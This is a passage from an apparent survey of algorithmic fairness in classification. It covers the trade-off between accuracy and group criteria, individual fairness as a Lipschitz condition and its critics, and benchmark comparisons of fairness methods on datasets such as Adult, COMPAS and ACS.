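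They tested the method for demographic parity and equal opportunity on three kinds of data. For a synthetic dataset, they could calculate the true probabilities. For a set of photographs, they estimated the probabilities by averaging the labels that about 50 people gave each image, and created both the outcome and the "sensitive" groups by sorting the pictures into categories such as animals and artefacts. For the Adult data, they used probabilities from a logistic regression. The estimated curve had lower error than those from three competing methods, including the one by Agarwal and colleagues, and varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, gave lower errors still in almost all the tests of demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which need not match the best attainable curve.

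The synthetic test is the most convincing because its soft labels are correct. On the Adult data, a low curve could partly reflect overconfident probabilities. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to people whose true probability is 0.7, the method estimates a 10% error rate for them when the real rate is 30%. A developer who compared a fair classifier with that curve would overestimate how much the classifier could improve. The curve also assumes a group-aware classifier, so a group-blind one may fall short of it even if it was trained well.

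### What the theorems assume

The formulas for the best fair classifier assume that the data distribution is known. In practice, a developer has to estimate the probabilities from records, which are scarce for small groups. The thresholds that are best for these estimates may not be best for the actual population. The base-rate bound depends only on the two base rates, so calculating it requires much less information.

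All the results also assume that the labels are correct. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list 30 good customers in group B as defaulters. Both groups would then have a true base rate of 60%, and the bound would not require any errors. The classifier that approved 60 people in each group would be 85% accurate against the records, but if the 30 extra people it approved were the wrongly listed ones, all its decisions would be correct. Other theorems give conditions under which a fairness constraint recovers accuracy lost to corrupted labels.

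Each frontier assumes a fixed set of features, so collecting better information can change it. If a bank obtains more informative records for group B, it can identify more of the group's good customers, which may raise accuracy and narrow the gap in true positive rates. Under demographic parity, better information can increase the measured loss of accuracy. A lender who knows nothing about the 200 applicants refuses everyone, is right 55% of the time and already satisfies parity. With perfect forecasts, a lender that uses group membership loses 15 percentage points of accuracy by imposing parity, but is still right 85% of the time.

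## Why Lipschitz-continuous classifiers inherit individual fairness

A decision rule can satisfy a group criterion and still treat similar people very differently. In 2017, a search for "brand strategist" on the German job site Xing returned a top ten whose gender mix passed a statistical test for parity. Yet a man with scores of 139 for work experience and 25 for education ranked 5th, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 ranked 30th. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) used this example to argue that fairness requires comparing individuals as well as groups. Berk's individual penalty compares people with the same label, whereas the older idea of individual fairness compares people by their features.

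### The definition as a Lipschitz condition

The standard definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It starts from a *metric* d(x, y), a number that expresses how different two people x and y are for the task at hand. A classifier M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

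where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, one standard choice of D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of a yes, so the condition becomes

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If the metric puts two loan applicants 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

A function f is *Lipschitz continuous* if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs,

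|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

The smallest L that satisfies the Lipschitz condition is the function's Lipschitz constant. Individual fairness is the Lipschitz condition with L equal to 1 and the fairness metric as the distance. A classifier with a constant of 0.5 under some distance is individually fair under a metric equal to half that distance, so choosing the constant is equivalent to choosing the scale of the metric.

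Many classifiers satisfy the Lipschitz condition for a given metric. Dwork and colleagues pick the one with the lowest expected loss. Linear programming can find it efficiently, although the condition must hold for every pair of people, and 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs.

How much accuracy a classifier loses depends on whether the metric separates people whose outcomes differ. Suppose applicant x would repay and applicant y would default, but the metric puts them only 0.2 apart. Their approval probabilities, p(x) and p(y), can then differ by at most 0.2, so the expected number of errors, (1 − p(x)) + p(y), is at least 0.8, even if the lender can forecast both outcomes perfectly. If the metric puts them 1 apart, the Lipschitz condition doesn't force any errors. Unlike the lower bound for demographic parity, this one doesn't depend on base rates.

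### The inheritance step

A developer can build individual fairness into the data instead of the classifier. The idea is to convert each person's features into a *representation* φ(x), a new list of numbers in which people who are similar for the task lie close together. Suppose the representation preserves the fair distances to within ε, so that for every pair

|distance(φ(x), φ(y)) − d(x, y)| ≤ ε

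Now let f be any classifier that takes the representation as its input and has Lipschitz constant L. Then

|f(φ(x)) − f(φ(y))| ≤ L × distance(φ(x), φ(y)) ≤ L × (d(x, y) + ε)

The first inequality is the definition of the Lipschitz constant, and the second follows from the preserved distances. With L = 0.5, ε = 0.02 and two people 0.1 apart, the outputs differ by at most 0.06.

The proof doesn't depend on labels, groups or training, so a credit bureau could prepare the representation without knowing what a bank will predict from it. Every classifier the bank trains would inherit the guarantee, provided somebody limits its Lipschitz constant L. Even then, two people at a distance of zero can receive outputs that differ by up to Lε. The proof uses only the assumption that similar people stay close in the representation. The assumption that dissimilar people stay apart helps accuracy by keeping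 the information that distinguishes them.

In practice, a representation may distort a few people's records badly. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) proves a version of the fairness guarantee that tolerates this. It takes a classifier that is individually fair on the original records and applies it to the converted ones. If the conversion moves at most a share δ of people by more than ε, the outputs differ by at most d(x, y) + 2ε for all but a share 2δ of random pairs. Both δ and ε double because either person in a pair may have moved. For example, if the conversion moves 5% of people by more than ε, the guarantee may fail for up to 10% of pairs.

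### The constant of a logistic regression

Logistic regression has a Lipschitz constant that is easy to bound. As in the method of Do and colleagues, two people's probabilities differ by at most a quarter of the difference between their weighted sums. Those sums differ by at most the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) times the ordinary straight-line distance between the people's features. Putting the two together,

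L ≤ (norm of the weights) / 4

With a norm of 2, the constant is at most 0.5, so the predicted probabilities for two people 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.05. The bound is nearly exact for probabilities close to one half, where sums of 0 and 0.2 give 0.500 and 0.550. It is loose for probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, sums of 3 and 3.2 give 0.953 and 0.961, a difference of only 0.008.

Adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, the usual guard against overfitting, therefore also tightens this bound. In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) recommend both this penalty and capping the weights directly for that purpose. Either can reduce accuracy. If no two people are more than 1 apart and the weight norm is 2, their sums can differ by at most 2. Sums from −1 to 1, for example, give probabilities from 0.27 to 0.73, so the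 model can't be confident about both good and bad risks.

### Why a hard threshold breaks the guarantee

The proof covers probabilities, but most lenders turn those into decisions with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and two applicants have probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501, one gets a loan and the other doesn't. Their outcomes differ by 1 however small the distance between them. If they are 0.01 apart, the ratio of the difference in outcomes to the distance is 100, and it grows without limit as applicants on opposite sides of the boundary get closer.

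This is why Dwork and colleagues use randomised decisions. If the lender approves the two applicants with probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501, their chances are nearly equal. Any later step that depends only on the decision drawn, such as assigning a loan officer, preserves the guarantee, but applying a threshold to the probability itself may not.

Randomising every decision in this way would lose a lot of accuracy. If an applicant's true repayment probability is 0.9, approving them is right 90% of the time, but approving them with probability 0.9 is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Randomising only the doubtful cases loses less accuracy. The lender could refuse everyone below 0.4, approve everyone above 0.6, and raise the chance of approval steadily from 0 to 1 in between. An applicant at 0.55 then has a 75% chance of approval, which raises the probability of error by only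 0.025 compared with certain approval.

This decision rule weakens the guarantee because the chance of approval rises five times as fast as the probability of repayment, and Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another. A logistic regression with a constant of 0.5 becomes a decision rule with a constant of up to 2.5, so two people 0.1 apart may differ by up to 25 percentage points in their chance of a loan. Randomising a narrower band of cases would make the decisions more accurate but weaken the guarantee further.

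### How iFair builds a representation

Lahoti and colleagues designed iFair to learn a representation that preserves fair distances. iFair describes each person as a blend of K *prototypes*, which are typical profiles it learns from the data. Nearer prototypes get larger shares of the blend. The share of prototype k is proportional to e^(−distance to k), so if there are two prototypes, at distances 1 and 2 from a person, that person's blend is 73% the first and 27% the second.

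The program chooses the prototypes, and a weight for each feature in the distance, by minimising

λ × data loss + μ × fairness loss

The data loss is the total squared difference between the original records and their blends. The fairness loss adds up, over all pairs of people, the squared difference between their distance in the new representation and their distance on the non-sensitive features. Neither loss uses outcome labels. The iFair-b version keeps the sensitive attribute in the data but starts it with a weight near zero.

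Two features of this design weaken its link to the inheritance proof. The fairness loss is a sum over pairs, so a small value doesn't guarantee that every pair's distortion is within ε. If the average squared distortion is 0.0004, for example, up to 4% of pairs could have distortions of 0.1 or more. The formula also uses the same learned feature weights in both distances, so the program can reduce the fairness loss partly by changing the metric it is meant to preserve.

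In the classification experiments, Lahoti and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three datasets and scored them against recorded labels. The sensitive attributes were race for COMPAS, sex for Census (the Adult data) and age for German Credit. They measured individual fairness by *consistency*, which is 1 minus the average difference between a person's prediction and those of their ten nearest neighbours on the non-sensitive features. The table also gives the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. LFR is an older representation method that also aims at demographic parity. The results for LFR and "iFair-b, balanced" use the settings that gave the best combination of AUC and consistency.

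| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | AUC | Consistency | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Original data | 66% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS | LFR | 59% | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS | iFair-b, balanced | 59% | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| COMPAS | iFair-b, most consistent | 55% | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Census | Original data | 84% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Census | LFR | 78% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
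| Census | iFair-b, balanced | 78% | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Census | iFair-b, most consistent | 76% | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Credit | Original data | 74% | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Credit | LFR | 71% | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Credit | iFair-b, balanced | 73% | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Credit | iFair-b, most consistent | 72% | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The balanced version of iFair-b raised consistency by 3 to 7 points and lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 points. The small accuracy loss on the Credit data is misleading, because about 70% of the people in it are good risks and a classifier that approved everyone would be almost as accurate. The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.59, which better reflects how much information the representation lost.

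Lahoti and colleagues concluded that iFair was fairer to individuals than LFR and at least as useful. The table doesn't support this on the Census data, where iFair-b's consistency was one point higher than LFR's but its AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.76 for LFR. iFair-b narrowed the selection gap on all three datasets, although it wasn't designed to. But on the Census data the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew from 0.10 to 0.22, so the benefit to groups depended on the fairness criterion.

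### When individual fairness brings group fairness

Whether similar treatment of individuals leads to similar treatment of groups depends on how far apart the groups are. The relevant measure is the *earthmover distance*. Imagine pairing every member of group A with a member of group B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. For groups of equal size, that smallest average is the earthmover distance. (For unequal groups, one person can be split between several partners.)

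The bound on the gap between groups follows in two steps. The difference between the groups' average outputs equals the average difference within the pairs, whichever way they are formed. Each of those differences is at most L times the distance between the two people. Choosing the best pairing gives

gap in average outputs ≤ L × earthmover distance

Suppose group A has members at 0.2 and 0.6 on some scale, and group B has members at 0.6 and 1.0. If we pair each member of A with a member of B to minimize the average distance between them, that distance is 0.4. The groups' average outputs from a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 can therefore differ by at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

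Dwork and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight when no two people are more than 1 apart, because some individually fair classifier then has a gap exactly equal to the earthmover distance. If the groups are far apart under the metric, individual fairness alone cannot guarantee demographic parity, although a particular classifier may still come close to it.

The same argument applies when we consider only people with the same outcome, such as those who would repay. The gap in true positive rates between groups, which equal opportunity requires to be zero, is then at most L times the earthmover distance between the groups' repayers. This distance can be small even when base rates differ widely.

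All these limits apply to average probabilities, so they cover actual decisions only if the lender makes each decision at random with those probabilities. If the lender applies a threshold instead, groups with close average probabilities can still have very different selection rates, as happened with the original prejudice remover and Zafar's covariance.

A developer can also try to move the groups closer together. Feng and colleagues trained a representation to keep as much of the original information as possible while reducing an estimate of the earthmover distance between groups. On the Adult data, with race as the sensitive attribute, average scores for the five recorded groups ranged from 0.153 to 0.261 with the original features and from 0.237 to 0.240 with the new ones. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted high earners who were high earners with the share of actual high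 earners found, fell from 0.64 to 0.42. The fairness goal probably caused only part of this drop, because a network of the same design that compressed the data without that goal scored 0.53.

The estimate of the earthmover distance comes from a linear function, so, like Zafar's covariance, it can detect only differences between the groups' averages. If everyone in one group is at 0 and the other group is split evenly between −1 and +1, the estimate is zero, but the true distance is 1. The close average scores in the experiment are evidence about the classifiers tested, and the theorem does not extend that result to every classifier that might use the representation.

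### When the groups lie far apart

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the hard case with two loan advertisements. A protected group makes up 10% of the population. The metric divides people into two clusters by creditworthiness, close together within a cluster and far apart across clusters. The weaker cluster contains 90% of the protected group and 10% of everyone else. Showing the better offer only to the stronger cluster is individually fair, but it reaches 10% of the protected group and 90% of the rest.

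Adding demographic parity leaves the lender almost no choice. Like the group-blind lender who knew only each applicant's postcode, a lender who treats people within a cluster alike can reach parity only by showing the better offer to the same share of both clusters. Creditworthiness then has no effect on who sees the offer. Without the parity requirement, a lender hostile to the protected group could satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still show the weaker cluster an insulting advertisement, driving away 90% of the group and only 10% of its other customers.

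"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes requiring parity, keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxing it between groups as little as possible. The method matches members of the protected group with members of the other group, keeping the total distance between matches as small as parity allows. It then gives each protected person the same chances as their matches.

A simplified version matches people by rank. Say the protected group has members at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale of creditworthiness, and the other group has members at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, whose chances of approval equal their positions. Matching gives the protected members chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Both groups then have the same average, and within each group the differences in treatment still match the differences in position. But two people at 0.5, one from each group, have chances of 0.9 and 0.5. (The full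 procedure spreads each person over several matches, so that similar members of the protected group also have similar matches.)

Group-specific thresholds create the same conflict. If the threshold is 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, an applicant from group A with a 50% chance of repaying is refused a loan, while an otherwise identical applicant from group B receives one. If the metric ignores group membership, the distance between the two is zero and the rule violates individual fairness. Separate weights for each group, as in the prejudice remover, can also violate it. A group-blind model always gives two people with identical features the same score, but a threshold can still lead to different decisions for people who are nearly identical.

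### Is the conflict real?

The conflict depends on the metric ignoring group membership. A different metric could count an applicant from group B as equivalent to one from group A whose probability is 0.2 higher. The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 then become a single threshold on the adjusted scale. Dwork and colleagues allow for such adjustments and compare them to some colleges' practice of adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

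Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, builds his argument on this flexibility. He imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model to invite more women, and a rejected man who complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns argues that the dispute is about why the groups differ. Someone who thinks men's better scores reflect unfair advantages can choose demographic parity, or an individual metric that corrects for those advantages. Someone who thinks the scores reflect free choices can choose an unadjusted metric, or a group criterion that accepts different base rates, such as *calibration*, which requires a given score to correspond to the same probability in every group. On this view, individual and group criteria conflict only when they rest on different assumptions about society.

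This is a persuasive account of what people disagree about, but it doesn't remove the mathematical conflict. Adding 100 points to every score in one group can equalise the averages while leaving one group's scores much more spread out than the other's. The earthmover distance between the two distributions would still be positive, and an individually fair classifier could still have unequal selection rates. A decision maker who believes the whole difference between groups is unjust would need to adjust the scores so that the full distributions match, which requires a much stronger claim about each individual than equalising the averages does.

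Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people as unique individuals. A model gives the same output to everyone with the same features, so its prediction for each person is still based on others who resemble them. Someone who objects to that is objecting to the use of any predictive model.

### The choice of metric

The whole guarantee depends on the metric d, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying the choice of metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator could set the metric or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision.

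Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that this makes the definition circular. He compares two universities whose admissions models both use race. One model favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for unequal access to preparation. Either model can be individually fair under a suitable metric. Distinguishing them requires a prior moral judgement about which differences should count, so the condition can't supply that judgement.

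Some researchers try to learn the metric by asking people which pairs of people are similar. Fleisher accepts that human judgement is unavoidable but doubts that averaging many answers will make it reliable. Averaging removes random errors but not a prejudice that most of the judges share. He recommends checking the results against group criteria, which can reveal a bias invisible in any single pair. He also argues that some moral values have no common scale, in which case no single number could express how similar two people are.

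The metric also leaves out what people want. Under the definition, similar people should have similar chances of each outcome. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) shows that this can harm the people it is meant to protect when their preferences differ. For instance, if two equally creditworthy customers want different kinds of loan, giving both the same chance of each kind serves neither well.

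### Rules that pass too easily

A classifier that gives everybody the same output has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it is individually fair under every metric. Fleisher's example is a college admissions system that rejects every applicant. His other example is a risk score whose makers raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. The differences between people's scores don't change, but everyone has grounds for complaint. The most consistent iFair models in the table come close to giving everybody the same output, with consistency of 0.97 to 0.99 and AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52.

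One reply is that Dwork and colleagues minimise the loss subject to the Lipschitz condition, so they would choose a constant classifier only when no other classifier that met the condition had a lower loss. This reply works if the decision maker loses by rejecting good applicants. But minimising the loss does not protect good applicants from a decision maker who is content to reject them, which is why Fleisher regards similar treatment as at most a necessary condition for fairness.

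The condition can also be too weak because L is too large. Every logistic regression has some Lipschitz constant. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, point out that every model has one on a finite dataset. It is the largest ratio of the difference in output to the distance between any two people with different features. Even a hard threshold passes this test with a constant of 100 or 1,000. Readers can therefore infer little about a classifier's fairness from the word "Lipschitz" unless the metric and a limit on L are stated.

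Fleisher also cites the opposite objection, from Johnson and Jordan, that a strict rule of similar treatment would forbid sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age. Randomising decisions around the cut-off would satisfy the rule, but few people would want driving licences allocated by lottery to teenagers near the minimum age.

### Measuring and enforcing the condition

Two people and their outputs are enough to demonstrate a violation of the Lipschitz condition. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues say that part of what makes a criterion individual is that any failure should produce finite evidence of unfairness. Certifying that no violation exists is harder, because checking every pair in a dataset leaves out future applicants. The weight norm of a logistic regression gives a guarantee that covers them, but only for the straight-line distance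 between features, or a metric at least as large after scaling.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tried to enforce similar treatment by smoothing each person's data towards that of their neighbours. They tested the method on the German Credit, COMPAS and Adult data, using recorded labels and straight-line distances. On average, their best nearest-neighbour version improved consistency by 4.5 percentage points, narrowed the selection gap by 13.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points compared with logistic regression. Their estimate of the Lipschitz constant fell by only 0.006. To make that estimate more stable, they used the 99th percentile of the ratios across pairs rather than the maximum. In a set of 1,000 people, this ignores the 5,000 or so pairs with the highest ratios, which are the most likely to prove a violation.

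Another recent method penalises differences in predicted probability between neighbours. In one experiment in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.3 reduced the measured unfairness by 9% and lowered the AUC only from 0.6742 to 0.6736. A weight of 0.1 also reduced the unfairness slightly, but it lowered the consistency of yes-or-no predictions with those of the five nearest neighbours from 0.880 to 0.874. The two measures can give opposite results for the same person. One person in the Adult data had the same predicted label as all five neighbours but ranked among the worst 0.3% for differences in probability. Another had a different label from all five but ranked among the best 0.01%, which can happen when the probabilities are nearly equal but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

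Researchers have not settled on one way to measure individual fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that group measures dominate the studies it covered, and that those studies applied individual measures inconsistently, with no single measure standing out. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that individual criteria still typically depend on a similarity metric made for the task. A bank that wanted to adopt the Lipschitz condition would first have to choose and defend a way to measure the distance between any two customers.

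## What benchmark experiments measure

Much of the evidence on how group fairness affects accuracy comes from benchmarks, experiments that run many methods on the same datasets. In one large benchmark, post-processing lost more accuracy than fair training, while in another it matched or beat every alternative. Both measured accuracy against the recorded labels, as did the other benchmarks described here. The two benchmarks differed in their starting models, the fairness criterion and the information each method could use, and these differences explain much of the disagreement.

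### The same method on different splits

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared four fairness methods with ordinary classifiers. Three were the prejudice remover, Zafar's covariance constraint, and Calders and Verwer's pair of naive Bayes models. The fourth adjusts each feature before training so that it has the same distribution in every group. The datasets were Adult, German Credit, two versions of the COMPAS data, and the exam results of 118 firefighters from a US Supreme Court case about promotions. Each method was trained on a random two thirds of the records and tested on the rest, ten times.

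No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. A single method's measured fairness also changed considerably between train-test splits. On the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, Zafar's constraint offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice.

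Small groups explain part of this variation. German Credit has 1,000 records, about 190 of them in the younger of two age groups. A test set with a third of the records contains 333 people, about 63 of them young. Suppose a classifier approves about three quarters of each age group and is right about three quarters of the time. Chance alone then produces a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points in measured accuracy and about 6 points in the selection gap. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) reports standard deviations of 2.2 and 6.0 points from training an ordinary classifier on these data ten times. An experimenter who used only one split could easily mistake chance variation for the effect of a fairness method.

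Islam and colleagues tested 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and found that the results of most variants changed little between training sets.

Data preparation also affects results. When Friedler's team recoded race from several categories to white and non-white, support vector machines trained on the adjusted features became more accurate. Han's team found that accuracies reported in earlier papers differed by up to 17 points on Adult and 9 on German Credit, more than most of the losses that researchers attribute to fairness. Experiments on COMPAS also use different selections of people: 6,167 in Friedler's, 7,214 in Islam's and 5,278 in Zafar's.

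Friedler's team also found that fairness measures based on error rates mostly rose and fell together, and tended to improve when accuracy improved. Measures based on selection rates formed a separate cluster. The team concluded that the trade-off is mainly between accuracy and the selection-rate measures, as one would expect from the base-rate bound.

### Frontiers and floors

Suppose one method narrows a selection gap from 20 points to 5 and is 83% accurate, while another narrows it to 10 points and is 84% accurate. These two results can't show which method is better. The experimenter has to run each method at many settings to trace its frontier, then compare accuracies at the same gap. Each method also needs the same number of tries at finding good settings, because a method with 50 tries has an advantage over one with five.

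A fairness method is useful only if it is more accurate than a constant predictor, which gives everyone the more common label and so leaves no gap. The table compares this predictor's accuracy with Han's results for ordinary group-blind training. The last column gives the average selection gap in percentage points and its standard deviation over ten runs. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the three ACS datasets, which come from the American Community Survey, as replacements for Adult.

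| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of constant predictor | Accuracy of ordinary training | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 75% | 85% | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS | Race | 55% | 67% | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| German Credit | Age | 70% | 75% | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| KDD Census (income) | Sex | 94% | 95% | 3.6 ± 1.6 |
| ACS Income | Sex | 59% | 82% | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| ACS Travel Time | Sex | 52% | 66% | 8.6 ± 0.5 |
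| ACS Mobility | Sex | 77% | 77% | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

On ACS Mobility, where the task is to predict whether someone has changed address, a classifier trained without a fairness method is hardly more accurate than one that always gives the same prediction, and it shows almost no gap between groups. Any fairness method will therefore seem to leave accuracy unchanged. On KDD Census, even a method that made the classifier useless would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point. Han and colleagues advised against testing fairness methods on several popular datasets because the gaps were too small or too unstable.

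### Which training method does best

Han's team ran 45,079 experiments on 14 tabular and image datasets, and some further experiments on text. Every classifier was group-blind, and the main comparison was on demographic parity. The methods included both the prejudice remover and a penalty on a smooth approximation of the selection gap. They also included *adversarial* training, in which a second model is trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's output, while the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail.

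A penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly predictions depend on the group, gave the best overall trade-off. Few earlier studies had used it for comparison. It did particularly well on tabular data and less well on images. With most methods, a larger penalty weight produced a smaller gap. The exception was adversarial training, which gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off.

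On tabular and image data, fairness also fluctuated much more than accuracy during training, so the choice of when to stop can change the result. An experimenter who watched the test results and stopped at the fairest moment would make the method look better than it is. Han's team decided in advance to stop once the step size had become very small.

### Two verdicts on post-processing

Islam's team concluded that post-processing gives a worse balance of accuracy and fairness than the alternatives. On average, it was 2 to 5% less accurate than methods that targeted the same fairness criterion before or during training. Every method that needed a separate classifier used logistic regression.

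However, the post-processing methods in this comparison made limited use of the model's scores. One, a version of Hardt's method, started from yes-or-no decisions and changed some of them according to group. Another changed the decisions of randomly chosen people in the group with the higher true positive rate. The third used scores to identify doubtful cases but changed decisions at random among them.

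Ignoring the scores can add many errors. Suppose a lender has to refuse ten people it would otherwise approve. Picking them at random from applicants whose average chance of repaying is 80% adds six expected errors, while picking ten people with a 55% chance adds only one. Islam's results are therefore evidence against these corrections, but much weaker evidence about group thresholds applied to good scores.

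In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested group thresholds with equalised odds as the fairness criterion. They argued that earlier comparisons had often been biased against thresholds. Researchers usually set thresholds to achieve exact equality, because popular software offered no other option, while the competing methods left some of the gap between groups. The competing methods also often had a more accurate underlying model.

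*Unprocessing* separates a model's quality from the effect of its fairness constraint. It takes a model trained for fairness and gives each group the threshold that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose a constrained model is 80% accurate, unprocessing raises it to 82%, and an ordinary model is 81% accurate. The constrained model then has better scores than the ordinary one, so setting thresholds for fairness should be tested on its scores too.

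The experiment followed these steps on each dataset:

1. Train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of a learning method and a fairness method (or none), with randomly chosen settings.
2. Unprocess all of them and select the most accurate on validation data, without regard to fairness.
3. Find the best group thresholds for that model's scores at each permitted violation of equalised odds, in steps of one percentage point.
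4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

Cruz and Hardt compared 11,000 models across 11 settings. Ten settings came from five ACS tasks with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, run first with four racial groups and then with two. The eleventh used a medical survey of 49,075 records. In every setting, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model gave accuracy at least as high as any other model's at the same level of fairness violation, within the margin of error. Among the other methods, Agarwal's repeated reweighting and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting, did best. The two methods that changed the data before training did worst.

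On ACS Income, unprocessing moved the constrained models into the same range of accuracy and unfairness as the unconstrained ones. This suggests that the constraints had mostly changed the models' decision thresholds and had little effect on what the models learned about people.

### How far the threshold result extends

On all five tasks, the most accurate model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. On ACS Income and ACS Public Coverage, that model came from ordinary training. On the other three tasks, it came from a fairness method whose thresholds the researchers then reset. A developer who trained only ordinary models might have gotten slightly lower accuracy on those three tasks.

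Some fairness methods were more accurate on new data than ordinary gradient boosting. A constraint only removes options, so it can't improve on a Bayes-optimal classifier, and ordinary training must have missed the optimum. Computing time may be one reason, since Agarwal's method took about ten times as long to train. Cruz and Hardt also cite research suggesting that fairness constraints can help a model learn rare cases or cope with changes in the data. An experimenter should give the ordinary model as much computation as the constrained one before crediting the constraint with the improvement.

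Several of the 11 settings were also easy. With two racial groups, the most accurate model violated equalised odds by less than 10 points on four of the five ACS tasks, and by less than one point on two of those. Results from the medical survey were harder to interpret because its small sample left wide margins of error.

The thresholds also require the decision maker to know and use each person's race. Han's team tested only group-blind models, so their results don't conflict with Cruz and Hardt's. Neither study shows whether a group-blind decision maker should choose fair training or a later correction.

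### Corrections without the group, and without retraining

*Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) develops a group-blind form of post-processing. For each person, the method estimates how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap and divides this by the expected errors it would add. It then reverses the decisions with the highest ratios.

Suppose two groups are equally large and group A has the higher selection rate. One approved applicant has a 55% chance of repaying and an 80% chance of belonging to group A. Rejecting this applicant reduces the gap in proportion to 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 and adds 0.1 expected errors, so the ratio of gap reduction to added errors is 12. Another approved applicant has a 70% chance of repaying and a 95% chance of belonging to group A. The same calculation gives a gap reduction of 1.8 and 0.4 added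 errors, for a ratio of 4.5. The method therefore rejects the first applicant before the second. For demographic parity, this is Menon and Williamson's group-blind rule in another form.

Chen and colleagues reported results on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA that were competitive with or better than those of methods applied during or after training, including some that used group membership. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues derived a training method and a correction from the same formula for the best group-blind classifier, and proved that both approach the same frontier as the data grow. The choice between them would then depend on how well each works with limited data and computation.

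A developer may also need to change the balance between fairness and accuracy after a model is in use, for instance if a regulator tightens a rule. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, address this for demographic parity when decisions can use group membership. They train a network to produce new features, then apply group thresholds that the developer can change at any time. Training moves people's features towards the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. Relaxing the limit on unfairness later changes only the decisions near this boundary, so having more people there lets the classifier recover more accuracy.

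They report better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than ordinary group thresholds give, and results competitive with fair training. Their method doesn't require retraining for each new fairness limit. These results are compatible with the theorem that group thresholds on true probabilities are optimal, because learned features can help only if the original model's probabilities were imperfect. Their own theorem concerns the accuracy gained by relaxing the limit, so a developer still has to check that accuracy under strict parity hasn't fallen.

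Methods that change the data have the weakest record in these comparisons. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) suggest that this is because general-purpose repairs try to make all the features independent of the group, although demographic parity requires only the predictions to be independent. If the task is to predict repayment, altering a feature that reveals the group but has no bearing on repayment achieves nothing, while altering income, which does predict repayment, may destroy useful information. Sohn and colleagues instead choose the changes to suit a particular prediction task. They report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than recent competitors across several kinds of model trained on the changed data. Testing several kinds is important because Islam's team found that the results of earlier pre-processing methods varied noticeably with the classifier,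 while those of post-processing barely changed.

### When fairness in training disappears on new data

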